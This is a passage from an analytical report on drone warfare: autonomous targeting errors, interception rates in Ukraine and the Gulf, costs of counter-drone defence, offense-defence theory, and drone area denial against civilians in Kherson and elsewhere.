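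The difficulty of telling friend from foe is one reason for the delay. The two armies use many of the same vehicles, and soldiers on foot look alike under camouflage. The software's accuracy also depends heavily on the mix of enemies and others in the area. For example, software might recognise 90% of enemy vehicles and mistake 10% of all others for enemies. In a district with 10 enemy vehicles and 90 belonging to farmers and friendly troops, it would pick out nine of each, so half its targets would be wrong. Along a front line with 90 enemy vehicles and 10 others, it would pick out 81 enemies and make one mistake. A test at the front could therefore make the software look much safer than it would be over farmland.

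Decoys make it harder for software to recognize targets. Both armies put out wooden and inflatable copies of guns and vehicles. These fool human pilots too, but a pilot can look from another angle or notice that a rocket launcher has left no tracks in the mud. Once an enemy learns what triggers the software, the same decoy may fool every drone that runs it until the software is updated.

Ordinary faults matter more when no pilot can correct them. In the attacks on Zaporizhzhia, one drone could not get past a building and others failed to explode. A pilot might have flown around the building or called off the attack when people walked into view.

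Calling off an attack is also a legal matter. The law of war requires attackers to distinguish civilians from fighters and not to attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military gain. Software that recognises a propane tank has not made that assessment. According to El País' *Un dron ruso completamente guiado por IA mató a tres civiles ucranianos* (2026), the Red Cross strongly opposes AI weapons that operate without human involvement, while some experts argue that they are safer. These weapons could be safer if the software made fewer mistakes than tired pilots in the same conditions, but nobody has published data showing this.

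Commanders also have practical reasons to stay involved. They may want to save drones for a more important target or stop an attack because their own troops have moved. They also want to know what each drone hit. Ukrainian crews earn points for verified strikes and exchange them for equipment, according to The Washington Times, and verification usually requires video, which a drone without an antenna can't send. Luzghin suggests that Russia makes up for the missing video by studying footage that residents of Ukrainian cities post online.

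Human operators can end up approving attacks without really judging them. Molfar Intelligence Institute cites research by Alexander Blanchard and Laura Bruun of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute on software that recommends targets to a person. People tend to trust such recommendations too readily, and faster software leaves them less time to check each one. If ten drones reached their targets within the same three minutes, a single operator would have an average of 18 seconds to judge each attack.

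Most of the reasons for keeping people involved assume that the attacker cares about hitting the wrong thing. Molfar argues that even a 25% error rate hardly matters when the drones are cheap and numerous. This is true if the errors only waste drones, but near homes or friendly troops, a quarter of the attacks could kill the wrong people. An attacker that doesn't care has much less need to involve a person in the decision, especially far behind the front, where its own soldiers aren't at risk.

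## How well defences stop large drone attacks

Ukraine reported stopping about 82% of the long-range drones that Russia launched at it in November 2026. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) reported stopping more than 90% of the long-range drones launched at it in the opening days of that year's war with Iran. Nobody publishes a comparable rate for the small drones that fly near a front line.

### Interception rates in Ukraine

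Most of the long-range drones that hit Ukraine are Shaheds, an Iranian design that Russia builds under the name Geran. The older type has a propeller and flies at less than 200 km an hour. The newer jet-powered types fly two or three times as fast, and Ukraine stops a smaller share of them.

| Period in 2026 | Launched | Stopped, all | Stopped, jet-powered | Stopped, slower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
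| October, Shaheds only | 6,473 | 75% | 66% | 89% |
| November, all types | 6,421 | 82% | no figure | no figure |
| 22–28 November, all types | About 1,900 | 83% | 77% | 91% |

The October figures are from the Armed Forces of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defence neutralised over 4,800 russian Shahed drones in October* (2026). The November total is from Owl Insight's *Ukrainian Armed Forces OWA UAV attacks in Russia* (2026), and the weekly figures are from h.ua's *Українські сили оборони знешкодили 83% російських БпЛА за тиждень 22–28 листопада* (2026).

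In late September Ukraine was stopping only 55% of jet drones, according to Zoria (2026), in *Ukraine's jet-drone kill rate just hit 55%*. By the last week of November, the share that got past had fallen by about half, from 45% to 23%. Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week*, reported that 255 jets got past that week, along with roughly 70 slower drones. Jets made up less than 60% of the launches but almost 80% of the drones that Ukraine failed to stop.

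h.ua's count of "stopped" drones includes both those that Ukraine shot down and those it "suppressed", which usually means jammed. A jammed drone may crash in a field or hit a house.

Decoys also affect the totals. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defense intercepted more than 8,000 air targets in October* (2026) lists 2,688 jet drones and 4,455 slower ones. The armed forces counted 4,859 Shaheds of both kinds, so only about 2,170 of the slower drones were Shaheds. The rest, just over half, were Parodiya decoys or Gerberas, which are cheap lookalikes that only sometimes carry explosives. Shooting down a decoy raises the interception rate without protecting anything, but defenders often can't tell that a drone is a decoy until afterwards.

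Owl Insight's missile figures for November can't be right, because it counts at least 159 launched at Ukraine and at least 194 shot down. Russia's defence ministry says it destroyed 15,848 Ukrainian drones that month but does not say how many Ukraine launched, so nobody can calculate Russia's interception rate.

The same problem arises with small drones. Ukraine says it neutralised more than 43,000 "tactical-level" drones in October. If Russia had flown the 15,000 FPV drones a day that its deputy prime minister says it can make, those 43,000 would be about 9% of the total. The true share could be much higher, because Russia probably flew fewer and because many drone failures caused by jamming go unrecorded. But there is no good evidence that defences stop most small drones.

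### Interception rates in the Gulf

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli attack on Iran, the UAE detected 209 Iranian drones and intercepted 195 (93%), according to Binnie (2026), in *Iran conflict 2026*. The Abu Dhabi newspaper Aletihad later reported a total of 1,475 drones detected and 1,385 intercepted (94%). The other 90 came down inside the country. By then, drones and missiles together had killed six people and injured 122.

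The published rate covers only the start of the war, because after 9 March the UAE announced detections but not interceptions, according to CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks*. Barton (2026), in *Iran conflict 2026*, reports that by the end of the month the UAE's defence ministry said it had "engaged" 1,977 drones, a count that could include misses. CSIS adds that the Gulf states' figures may include drones that American forces shot down.

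The Gulf defences also had advantages that Ukraine lacks. The United States had moved extra missile batteries and 200 fighter aircraft to the region before the war, according to JINSA (2026), a Washington think tank that favours close military ties with Israel. American and Israeli aircraft were bombing Iran's launchers. Iran launched around 700 drones and missiles a day, as many as Russia on its busiest days, but only for the first two or three days. Its launches then fell sharply.

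Even so, the defence was expensive and imperfect. JINSA reports that Iranian strikes on radars weakened the warning network. According to CSIS's *Renewed Iran War Would Test Diminished Interceptor Inventories*, by July the United States had fewer than 1,000 Patriot interceptors and Iran had extensively damaged bases.

### Methods of stopping drones

Jamming is the cheapest method because one transmitter can affect many drones and uses no ammunition. It blocks the pilot's radio link or the satellite signals a drone uses to navigate. On many days in 2025, Ukraine's air force credited jamming for a third or more of the drones it stopped. However, fibre-optic drones have no radio link to jam or detect. They unreel a thin glass fibre that carries video to the pilot and commands back, though the spool adds weight and the fibre can snag or break. Iran used such drones in 2026, according to JINSA.

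Camera-based navigation and terminal guidance similarly make jamming less effective. Kryzhanivska reported in October that Russia has also fitted Gerans with magnetometers, which work as electronic compasses. Defenders increasingly have to destroy or physically block such drones.

Guns still work well against slow drones. Ukraine mounts machine guns and light cannon on trucks, and these mobile teams and interceptor drones together stop most of the slower drones, according to *Ukraine's sky has two kinds of threats now* (Zoria, 2026). But the guns have a range of only a kilometre or two, so a team has to be near the drone's path, and it has very little time to fire at a jet drone.

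Interceptor drones have done most to change the air war over Ukraine. These small, fast drones crash into the attacker or explode beside it. They cost $800 to $3,000 each, according to BISI's *The Shahed model* (2026). *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026) found that they had destroyed more than 3,500 Russian drones of various types by May 2026. In March, Ukraine signed ten-year agreements to export its systems to Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the UAE. The Strategist's *Not just drones, but massed swarms of them* argues that interceptor drones let a defender "fight cheap mass with cheap mass", but that their range and speed limit the area they can protect. They can also depend on other countries' equipment. When restrictions on American satellite services disrupted Ukraine's defences in October, some units were stopping around 80% of jet drones, according to Euronews' *Ukraine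 improves drone interception rates despite Starlink disruptions* (2026).

Large missiles can destroy almost any drone, but there are too few of them. The Gulf states generally saved their Patriots for missiles and used helicopters, fighters and short-range weapons against drones. Smaller missiles may make up the shortfall. The Estonian firm Frankenburg makes one that weighs under 2 kg, has a range of 2 km and can hit targets flying at up to 600 km an hour, according to Defense Express' *How Fast Can Cheap Interceptor Missile Against Jet-Powered Drones Go From Idea*. The missile went from concept to first interception in 13 months. The firm had hoped to make several hundred a week by autumn 2025 but had not begun mass production by then.

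Lasers burn through a drone's body or blind its camera. In November 2025 Britain's defence ministry said its DragonFire laser had shot down drones flying at up to 650 km an hour, at about £10 a shot. A year later Kryzhanivska reported that Ukraine's Blysk laser had brought down its first jet-powered Geran. One combat success is encouraging, but a laser can attack only one drone at a time, and cloud or dust weakens the beam.

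High-power microwaves damage a drone's electronics and can hit many drones at once. The most impressive public trial was in Indiana in August 2025, when the American firm Epirus brought down all 61 drones, 49 of them with a single pulse, though the company chose the drones and the conditions. A British system reached about a kilometre in trials that year, which is enough to defend an airfield but not a town.

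Nets are the simplest defence against small drones, but they give no protection against a 200 kg Shahed. Ukraine and Russia both hang nets over roads near the front, so that an FPV drone tangles or explodes before it reaches a vehicle. Early in 2026 Ukraine announced plans to cover about 4,000 km of road. Drivers value the nets, but there seems to be no published comparison of losses on covered and uncovered roads.

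### Cost exchange

Mukhina (2026), in *Ukraine's top war charity names only way to save*, puts the cost of stopping one jet drone at $2,000 to $4 million, depending on the method. The attacker's price matters as much as the defender's. UNITED24 Media's *Russia Sends Hundreds of Drones and Missiles at Ukraine a Day* prices a Shahed at $100,000 and a Patriot PAC-3 missile at $5 million. The table shows how much a defender would spend per dollar the attacker spent if each drone took two shots to stop.

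| Defence | Cost of two shots | Against a $100,000 Shahed | Against a $500 FPV drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interceptor drone at $800 | $1,600 | $0.016 | $3.20 |
| Interceptor drone at $3,000 | $6,000 | $0.06 | $12 |
| Patriot PAC-3 | $10 million | $100 | $20,000 |

With interceptor drones, defenders therefore now spend less to stop a Shahed than the attacker spends on it. This would hold even if a Shahed cost $20,000 to $50,000, the price that Kelly Grieco of the Stimson Center, a think tank, gave Middle East Eye for Iran's version. Defenders spend more than the attacker when they use interceptors against FPV drones, which cost less than the interceptors. Soldiers can use shotguns or nets, which are cheaper but protect only a very small area. The table also leaves out the cost of radars and of the crews who have to be on duty every night.

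Some analysts think the cost exchange is the wrong measure. Tom Karako of CSIS said in Breaking Defense's *Iran's targeting of our THAAD/TPY-2 radars is a 'big freaking deal'* (2026), "It's not about the cost per round." He has a point, because a $5 million missile is worth buying if it saves a power station. But a defender that fires such missiles every night will run out of them. Russia launched more than six times as many Shaheds in October as there were Patriot missiles in the American stockpile in July. The Brussels think tank Bruegel recommends intercepting drones more cheaply and attacking the enemy's drone factories.

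### How saturation works

Suppose a defence can engage 500 drones in one attack and stops 90% of those it engages. Every drone beyond the 500th gets through.

| Drones in the attack | Engaged | Stopped | Get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 250 | 225 | 25 |
| 500 | 500 | 450 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 450 | 550 |
| 2,000 | 500 | 450 | 1,550 |

If a defence can engage at most 500 drones and stops 90% of those it engages, doubling an attack from 500 to 1,000 drones raises the number that get through from 50 to 550. Improving its accuracy to 100% would still let 500 through, while doubling its capacity at 90% accuracy would let through only 100. The interception rate in small attacks is therefore a poor guide to the rate in much larger ones.

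The number of drones a defence can stop also depends on how long they stay within range. A propeller drone flying at 180 km an hour takes ten minutes to cross a 30 km zone, while a jet drone at 500 km an hour takes less than four. A crew that needs three minutes for each interception could engage three propeller drones in that zone but only one jet drone. This helps explain why Ukraine's results got worse when Russia started using jet drones, even though Russia was not launching more drones overall.

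Real defences probably fail more gradually than the example, because some crews run out of interceptors before others. Ukraine's figures don't show a sudden collapse. Russia's largest night attack in November involved 707 drones, and Ukraine stopped 82% of drones over the month. But the 707 drones were spread over many hours and a very large country. No one has publicly tested a defence against tens of thousands of drones at once.

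### Attack first, defence later

If both sides keep buying more drones, the attacker may benefit at first and the defender later. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) argue in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* that growing investment by both sides often has this effect. They model the attacker's expected success as a function of the two sides' investments, then increase both while keeping their ratio fixed.

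Their simplest example is an invasion. Suppose a border has ten points where an army could attack, and each has room for at most one unit of troops. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so it spreads its army evenly, while the attacker concentrates its army. The force that breaks through at each attacked point is the attacker's force there minus twice the defender's.

| Size of each army | Defenders at each point | Points attacked | Force that breaks through |
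|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 2 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 3 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 4 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 5 | 0 |

The armies are equal in size in every row. While they are small, growth helps the attacker, which can exploit thin places in the defender's line. Once they are large enough, the defender can cover the whole line. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this "defensive saturation", which here refers to the defender's full coverage, not to an attack that overwhelms it.

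They doubt that missile defence works this way. If A missiles attack a ship, the defender fires D interceptors, each interceptor hits with probability P and each surviving missile hits the ship with probability Q, the expected number of hits is:

Q × A × (1 − P)^(D/A)

If P is 70% and Q is one, 30 missiles hit when 100 are fired at 100 interceptors, and 300 hit when there are 1,000 of each. The number of hits keeps rising as both sides grow equally, unless the defender can build something like a wall of interceptors, and they would probably get in one another's way. Drones might do better as interceptors because they can coordinate, hover in place and engage several attackers one after another. Garfinkel and Dafoe thought it "plausible but far from certain" that defence would eventually win in fights between drone swarms.

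They give four conditions that together are enough to produce the pattern. The war in Ukraine provides some evidence on each:

- **Full coverage of a point stops nearly everything there.** Ukraine comes close with slow drones, at about 90%, but not yet with jets.
- **A defender that spends enough can fully cover every point.** This may be possible around a base. Ukraine is nowhere near it as a country.
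- **At lower spending, the attacker can find thinly covered points.** The radar gaps that UNITED24 Media describes suggest that it can.
- **Local successes add up to overall success.** This is true of a bombing campaign, where each power station or house counts separately.

At first, the events of 2026 fitted the argument well. Harasym and colleagues tracked weekly launches and interceptions and found that Ukraine's interceptor drones kept up with Russia's launches as both sides expanded. Russia launched 2,500 drones in one week in May, Ukraine shot them down at a high rate, and Russian launches then declined. Russia sent about 350 jet drones in June and 1,500 in July, and the gap between launches and interceptions widened again until Ukraine adapted in the autumn.

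The jets do not refute Garfinkel and Dafoe's theory, which distinguishes between having more of a weapon and having a better one, but they limit its use as a forecast. The theory predicts what happens if numbers grow while technology stays the same. In Ukraine the technology changed within weeks of the defence getting ahead, so the defender may keep approaching full coverage against a drone that the attacker is about to replace.

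### The sceptics of 2022

Some researchers disputed the idea that drones favour the attacker before most of this happened. *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War* (Calcara et al., 2022) studied the wars in Libya, Syria and Nagorno-Karabakh and concluded that drones were vulnerable and needed costly equipment and trained operators. A companion article, *Will the Drone Always Get Through?* (Calcara, Gilli and colleagues, 2022), examined the engineering. Small drones are harder to detect, but less so than people assume. Radar range varies with the fourth root of how strongly the target reflects, so a drone that reflects a tenth as much is still detectable at 56% of the distance. Defenders can adjust radars that ignore slow objects, and can mount radars on masts or aircraft to find low-flying drones. Slow drones are also easy targets for simple guns.

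Much of this has held up. Ukraine stops nine in ten of the slow Shahed drones, partly with machine guns, and now has a Swedish radar aircraft that can track targets 300–400 km away. Ukraine's own Turkish TB2 drones, which weigh about 700 kg, did well in the first weeks of the invasion but mostly disappeared from the front as Russia organised its air defences. Calcara and colleagues also pointed out that defenders can use large numbers of drones, which could lead to a "bloodless bloodbath of robots". The use of interceptor drones against Shaheds is close to that.

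The weakness in the critics' analysis is that it left out Shaheds and FPV drones, which have mattered most since. It covered only drones heavier than 600 kg, far more than either of these weighs, and set the smallest aside because their short range and light payload made them useful "at most, to the tactical level". The critics also judged drones against the best air defences available, and few countries have enough of those to protect more than a few places. West Point's Modern War Institute still argues that drones are important but not revolutionary. That may be right about who wins wars, but people who live outside the defended areas are still exposed to attack.

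### Bases, cities and farmland

A short-range defence protects only the area around it, so the cost of defence depends heavily on how spread out the valuable sites are. A missile with a range of 2 km, like Frankenburg's, covers a circle of about 12.6 square kilometres. The table shows how many launch sites would be needed if these circles fitted together without gaps or overlaps.

| Place | Area | Launch sites |
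|---|---|---|
| Air base, 3 km on each side | 9 km² | 1 |
| Kyiv | About 840 km² | 67 |
| Average Ukrainian district | About 4,400 km² | 350 |

A base also has soldiers on duty and its own radar, and falling debris endangers few civilians there. It can harden its shelters or move its aircraft. A city can't move, but it has enough people and expensive buildings in each square kilometre to justify a dense defence, which is why Kyiv has one.

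Farmland has the least value per hectare. One of those circles contains about 1,250 hectares. At four tonnes a hectare and $200 a tonne, a year's wheat harvest from that area is worth about $1 million, a fifth of the price of one Patriot missile. Nets couldn't cover much farmland either. If a covered road is ten metres wide, the 4,000 km of netting Ukraine plans would cover 4,000 hectares, about the size of one large farm.

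A farming district has some protection because it contains few targets worth a $100,000 drone. This protection is weaker near a front line, where a $500 drone can attack a tractor. A government with limited money will still defend bases and cities first, and may leave the countryside to rely on distance, warning and the threat of retaliation.

### Who gains more from capable AI?

Capable AI would probably help defenders more than attackers in places that already have good defences, and attackers more everywhere else. Defenders' best opportunity is to increase the number of drones they can intercept, which matters most in a large attack. If one pilot can make three interceptions during an attack, engaging 500 drones takes about 170 pilots on duty. Software that let each pilot supervise ten times as many interceptors would allow the same pilots to engage about 5,000 drones, if they had enough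 interceptors. This software's task is also easier than that of the attacker's software, because it has to find a machine in the sky rather than tell a soldier from a farmer, and a mistake usually wastes an interceptor. It still has to avoid friendly drones and passenger aircraft.

Better signal processing would help radars tell small drones from birds, and AI could combine data from thousands of cheap sensors into one picture. But attackers have already gained from narrower AI, which has made jamming less useful. The attacker also chooses the time, the place and often the next design. After the first large attacks by jet-powered drones in July, Ukraine took about five months to raise its interception rate against them to 77% in late November. If AI halved the design time for both sides, defences would recover sooner after each new drone appeared, but building new interceptors and distributing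 them across a country would still take time.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that AI developed for defence can also speed up attack, with unpredictable effects on the balance between attack and defence. The vision software that steers an interceptor into a Shahed can also steer an FPV drone into a truck.

Any advantage for defence also depends on someone paying for it. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), a paper about cyberattacks, argues that an attacker who invests will gain on a defender who doesn't, whatever Garfinkel and Dafoe's theory predicts at high levels of spending. Large technology companies will buy the new defences, but many smaller organisations won't. Something similar is happening with drones. Kryzhanivska reported that Nova Poshta, Ukraine's largest private delivery company, now shoots down Shaheds. Nova Poshta has depots across the country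 and can afford to do this, but a village of small farms probably can't.

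## State drone attacks on civilians, homes and farmland

Small drones are already driving people out of villages that have little air defence. The best records come from the lower Dnipro River in southern Ukraine, which has separated the Russian and Ukrainian armies since November 2022. Russian soldiers on the eastern bank use live video to steer drones across the water into the city of Kherson and the towns and villages on the Ukrainian side. The front there hardly moves, and many civilians have stayed. *Killzone* (Poberezhnyi, Harary et al., 2025), a study by Truth Hounds, a Ukrainian group that documents war crimes, reports that many settlements along the river still have 20–50% of their pre-war population.

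### The UN inquiry into Kherson

The most thorough investigation is by the Independent International Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine (2025), which the UN Human Rights Council appointed. Its first paper on the drones, in May 2025, drew on 91 interviews, more than 300 videos and over 600 posts on the messaging service Telegram, according to The Kyiv Independent. For a second report that October, the commission interviewed 226 people and established where 247 videos came from. That report also covered deportations, so not all the interviews concerned drones.

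In May the Commission described attacks on Kherson city and 16 other places along more than 100 km of the river, according to UN Geneva (2025). By October it had found the same pattern along more than 300 km across three regions. Local authorities told it that short-range drones had killed over 200 civilians there and injured over 2,000 since July 2024. They also counted almost 3,000 damaged or destroyed houses, though that figure seems to include damage from other weapons.

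The Commission concluded that Russian forces had committed murder as a crime against humanity, which is a killing that forms part of a widespread or systematic attack on civilians. In October it added forcible transfer of population, a crime that includes making conditions so coercive that people have no real choice but to leave, even if soldiers do not physically remove them. The Commission found that the attacks had driven out thousands of people. It inferred a policy from how long the attacks had lasted and from the use of the same methods by many drone units under one command.

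The evidence that the attacks were deliberate is strong. The operators could see their targets, and some followed people home before attacking. They repeatedly hit clearly marked ambulances and fire engines. Investigators found no sign of soldiers at or near the places they examined. However, Poberezhnyi and colleagues acknowledge that soldiers in front-line towns shop and sleep among civilians, and they describe one probable accident, in which a drone fell on a market in Nikopol and injured eight people. Some strikes may therefore have had a military aim or been accidents, but accidents do not explain years of attacks on rescue crews.

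Russia does not recognise the Commission and left 35 written requests unanswered. It has denied throughout the war that it deliberately attacks civilians. One Russian drone unit says on its Telegram channel that its pilots "work selectively", but it has also posted videos there from what it calls the "red zone", a strip about 2.5 km deep along the river where, according to Russian channels, any vehicle is a target. The blogger who apparently introduced the term had already left active service, so his map of the zone is not a military order, but channels linked to serving units adopted it.

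The Commission could not determine whether Ukraine does the same on the other bank, as Russia claims, because it had no access to the area and Moscow did not reply. By April 2025, UN monitors had verified 3,030 civilian casualties of short-range drones across Ukraine, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Russia's short-range drone strikes cause over 3,000 civilian casualties in Ukraine*. Ukrinform's *Russian drones deliberately target civilians in frontline areas* reports that the monitors attributed 89% to Russian attacks on Ukrainian-held territory. The Kherson region accounted for 62% of those. The Russian share may be somewhat too high, since the monitors can verify very little in occupied areas.

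Casualties have since risen. In July 2026 short-range drones killed 111 civilians in Ukraine and injured 710, the most in any month of the war, according to Frontliner's *The drone sees its target*. In October they killed 68 and injured 380, according to the UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine's *Protection of Civilians in Armed Conflict — October 2026* (2026). In a report that month, the Commission concluded that Russia's long-range drone and missile attacks on power and heating were also crimes against humanity, according to United Nations in Ukraine's *Russian authorities committed crimes against humanity through attacks on Ukraine’s energy infrastructure* (2026).

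### How drones empty a place

Most of the drone attacks on Kherson hurt nobody. In March 2025 the city had 600–700 attacks a week. If that rate held through May, it had about 8,500 in three months. Poberezhnyi and colleagues counted 313 civilians killed or injured in Kherson and neighbouring Antonivka over the same period, or about one for every 27 attacks. The attacks that hurt nobody still damaged property and kept people indoors.

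| March–May 2025 | Civilians killed or injured | Homes damaged | Vehicles damaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kherson and Antonivka | 313 | 106 | 135 |
| Nikopol | 45 | 49 | 47 |
| Villages of the Kutsurub community | 5 | 22 | 8 |

In the Kutsurub villages, drones damaged more than four homes for every person they hurt, while in Kherson they hurt three people for every home they damaged. Casualty counts therefore understate what rural homeowners lose. Residents told the Commission that, after months of danger, losing their house was often what finally made them leave.

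Drones do this much damage because the operator can watch an area and choose what to hit. An attack on one delivery van affects everyone who depends on it. In the village of Vyshchetarasivka, drones attacked at least five cars carrying food, and by early 2025 suppliers had cut their visits and food was short. Drivers coming from Nikopol increasingly choose a safer route of more than 80 km, which takes an hour and a half, over the direct 47 km road, which takes 55 minutes. In Antonivka, buses, ambulances and utility crews stopped coming at the end of 2024.

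Attacks on repair crews make the damage last. One man told the Commission that drones arrive within 15 to 20 minutes if their operators notice repair work. An ambulance in the Kherson region came back from the repair shop and ran for 12 days before another attack put it out of service. In the village of Sadove, a drone injured two men who were mending a water supply that artillery had broken. When residents tried to put out house fires themselves, more drones flew overhead.

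Residents keep their doors shut and hang no washing outside, because drone operators look for signs that people live there. These precautions save lives but end most outdoor work. In the village of Tiahynka, a drone delivered a note reading "Old man, get out of here or we'll kill you" to the last remaining resident.

The result is area denial, which does not require Russian soldiers to cross the river and gives Russia no control over the land. Russia only has to make ordinary activities, such as driving to a shop, dangerous enough that most people leave. Those who stay are mainly people who are old, disabled, too poor to move, or looking after relatives or property.

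### Fields, water and animals

There is less evidence of attacks on farms than on homes. Witnesses told the Commission that drones struck while they were gardening or looking after animals. Russian drones have attacked generators that power village wells. They have also attacked at least seven of Nikopol's petrol stations, more than half the total, and farmers need that fuel too. In September 2025 a Russian drone killed Oleksandr Hordiienko, who headed the Kherson region's farmers' association.

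Nobody seems to have published a reliable count of the fields that farmers abandoned because of drones, and it would be hard to make one. The destruction of the Kakhovka dam in June 2023 left 94% of the Kherson region's irrigation systems without water, according to Ukraine's agriculture ministry, and mines and shelling had already closed many fields. A drop in the region's harvest is therefore poor evidence of how drones affected farming.

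It takes few attacks to make farming unprofitable, however. Suppose a farmer grows 50 hectares of wheat worth $40,000 a year, and the fields need 20 days of tractor work. If there is a 1% chance on each of those days that a drone destroys his $100,000 tractor, he has an 18% chance of losing it during the year. His expected loss is about $18,000, nearly half the value of the crop, before he has paid for seed or fuel. Ordinary insurance rarely covers war damage. He may also be killed. He would probably stop farming long before drones had hit most of the tractors in his district. He would then have trouble selling his farm, and a homeowner would have as much trouble selling a house.

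### Trapped in Oleshky

People can also become too frightened to leave. Oleshky, a town across the river from Kherson that Russia has occupied since 2022, had about 24,000 residents before the invasion and has about 2,000 now. Drones can't account for the whole fall, because many people fled the occupation and the flood from the Kakhovka dam hit the town hard.

Human Rights Watch (2026) interviewed six people who had escaped Oleshky. They described drones constantly overhead and mines on the roads out. One man watched a neighbour bleed to death over two hours after stepping on a mine, because the ambulance could not reach them and there was nowhere to carry him. The town's last grocery store stopped opening regularly in January 2026, and by 24 June the town had gone nearly a month without a food delivery, according to UN News' *Thousands trapped in southern Ukraine struggle to survive* (2026).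 UN monitors received reports of at least 29 civilian deaths in Oleshky and nearby Hola Prystan in the first half of the year.

Ukraine blames Russia for the crisis. Euromaidan Press' *Drone-and-mine siege* reports that Russia rejected a humanitarian corridor in the spring. But Human Rights Watch found credible signs that Ukrainian forces may have used drones and mines on the roads around the town, though it did not determine who was responsible for particular attacks. Six interviews are a small basis for judging a whole town, but people the UN interviewed separately described much the same conditions.

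A local ceasefire in the autumn finally allowed an aid mission to enter and hundreds of people to leave, according to Euronews' *Russia resumes attacks on Ukraine's Kherson region after truce ends, Kyiv says* (2026). The ceasefire ended overnight on 2 November. By 5 November, Russian attacks in the Kherson region had killed one civilian and injured at least ten others, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Russian attacks kill 9, injure 19 across Ukraine over past day* (2026).

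### Ethiopia and Sudan

Ethiopia's government used a different kind of drone in its war in the northern region of Tigray. On 7 January 2022, an air strike on a camp for displaced people in Dedebit killed more than 50. Fragments at the site matched a guided bomb carried by the TB2, a Turkish drone flown by a crew on the ground. The UN human rights office reported that a suspected drone strike on a flour mill in Mai Tsebri killed 17 people three days later. The same office reported that government drones killed 248 civilians in the last five months of 2023, during a later conflict in the Amhara region.

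These drones had live cameras and human crews, as the ones in Kherson do. But an army with a few large, expensive drones cannot watch every road. It can punish a town or frighten people away from a market, but then it has to send the drones elsewhere. Bombing a mill leaves farmers for miles around with nowhere to grind their grain, but it doesn't stop them from working in their fields the next morning.

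Since 2023 Sudan's army has been fighting the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary army that declared its own government in 2025. Both sides have used drones. On 4 December 2025 drones hit a kindergarten in Kalogi, and then the hospital where rescuers were taking the injured. The World Health Organization counted 114 dead, 63 of them children, and Sudanese officials blamed the RSF. In January 2025 a drone attack on the Merowe dam's power station blacked out much of northern Sudan, where many farms along the Nile irrigate with electric pumps. Some of the long-range drones used in Sudan fly to preset points, and pilots fly others remotely. There is no good public evidence that any of them chose their own targets in these attacks.

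### Mines, shells, snipers and sieges

Landmines, an older means of area denial, need no pilot, battery or radio and can stay dangerous for decades, but they cannot follow anyone or tell a bus from a tank. An attacker needs new drones every day, so the danger ends if the attacks stop. During the October ceasefire, the UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine recorded no civilian casualties from attacks in the Kherson region, but mines continued to hurt people. A landowner can farm the day after the drones stop, unless they have also dropped mines, as Russian drones have on roads near the river.

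Artillery can destroy a village faster than small drones can, but it is less selective. A resident of Vyshchetarasivka said that shelling cuts cables, which electricians can replace, while drones burn out transformers, which cost far more. A siege normally requires soldiers all the way around a city. The RSF, for example, built an earth bank more than 30 km long around El Fasher before capturing it in October 2025. In Kherson, however, Russian forces across the river can use drones to close roads without setting up checkpoints.

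Snipers are probably the closest comparison. During the siege of Sarajevo in the 1990s, snipers watched streets and shot people fetching water, and an international court later convicted the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić of spreading terror among civilians. But a sniper needs a line of sight and seldom hits anything more than a kilometre or two away. A drone pilot can search behind buildings ten kilometres away and burn down a house, so the same tactic now works over whole farming districts and against property as well as people.

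### What full autonomy would change

Area denial already requires few people. Kherson's 650 attacks a week come to about 93 a day. If each crew of four made five attacks a day, 19 crews, or about 75 people on duty, could sustain that rate. Full autonomy would reduce the number of people needed, but the attacks are possible without it. Autonomy would make more difference over a larger area. Attacking an area a hundred times as large with the same intensity would take about 7,500 people, and software that let each crew handle ten times as many drones would cut that to 750.

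Autonomy would also extend the hours of coverage, but the gain would be limited. Residents already report drones at night and in bad weather. If each flight gives 20 minutes over a village, keeping one drone there around the clock takes 72 flights a day. Software would replace three shifts of pilots, but people or machines would still have to change the batteries.

Better target recognition would not have protected many people in Kherson, because the pilots could often see that their targets were civilians. Software follows whatever rule its owner gives it, and the red zone rule that any moving vehicle is a target is much easier to automate than telling a farmer from a soldier. Very good recognition could also make persecution more precise, for example by letting an attacker hit one family's farm and spare the neighbours. No case described here involved software that could do this.

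Autonomy could make prosecution harder. The Commission relied on the live cameras, which left "no doubt" about what the operators knew. If no one is watching, prosecutors would have to prove what the commander intended when choosing the area and the type of target. That is possible, since a commander who orders attacks on everything that moves in an inhabited village is responsible for the result. But if a drone sends back no video, its owners have no footage to post online, and fewer crew members could testify. Investigators would depend more on wreckage, as they did after the strike on the Zaporizhzhia gas station.

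Some pilots may also have called off attacks after recognising a civilian. Investigators record only the attacks that happened, so nobody knows how often pilots do this, or how many more people would die if software made the decision.

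## Drone attacks by armed groups

Armed groups in at least 17 countries attacked with drones in 2025. *What's driving conflict today?* (2025), a review by ACLED, which records political violence worldwide, counts 469 rebel groups, militias, gangs and cartels that have attacked with drones at least once in five years. Of these, 58 did so for the first time in 2025. Many of the 469 are probably small, since Myanmar alone has hundreds of local militias. The count also gives equal weight to a group that dropped one grenade and a group that attacks every week.

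Haugstvedt (2024) traces the first recorded drone attack by an armed group to 2006, when the Lebanese group Hezbollah launched three armed drones. His dataset has 1,122 incidents up to 2023, and 91.3% took place in the Middle East and North Africa, according to HSToday's *Drones as a Terrorist Tool*. That leaves fewer than 100 for the rest of the world in 18 years, which is surely too low, because Mexico's defence ministry counted 260 drone attacks by cartels in the first eight months of 2023.

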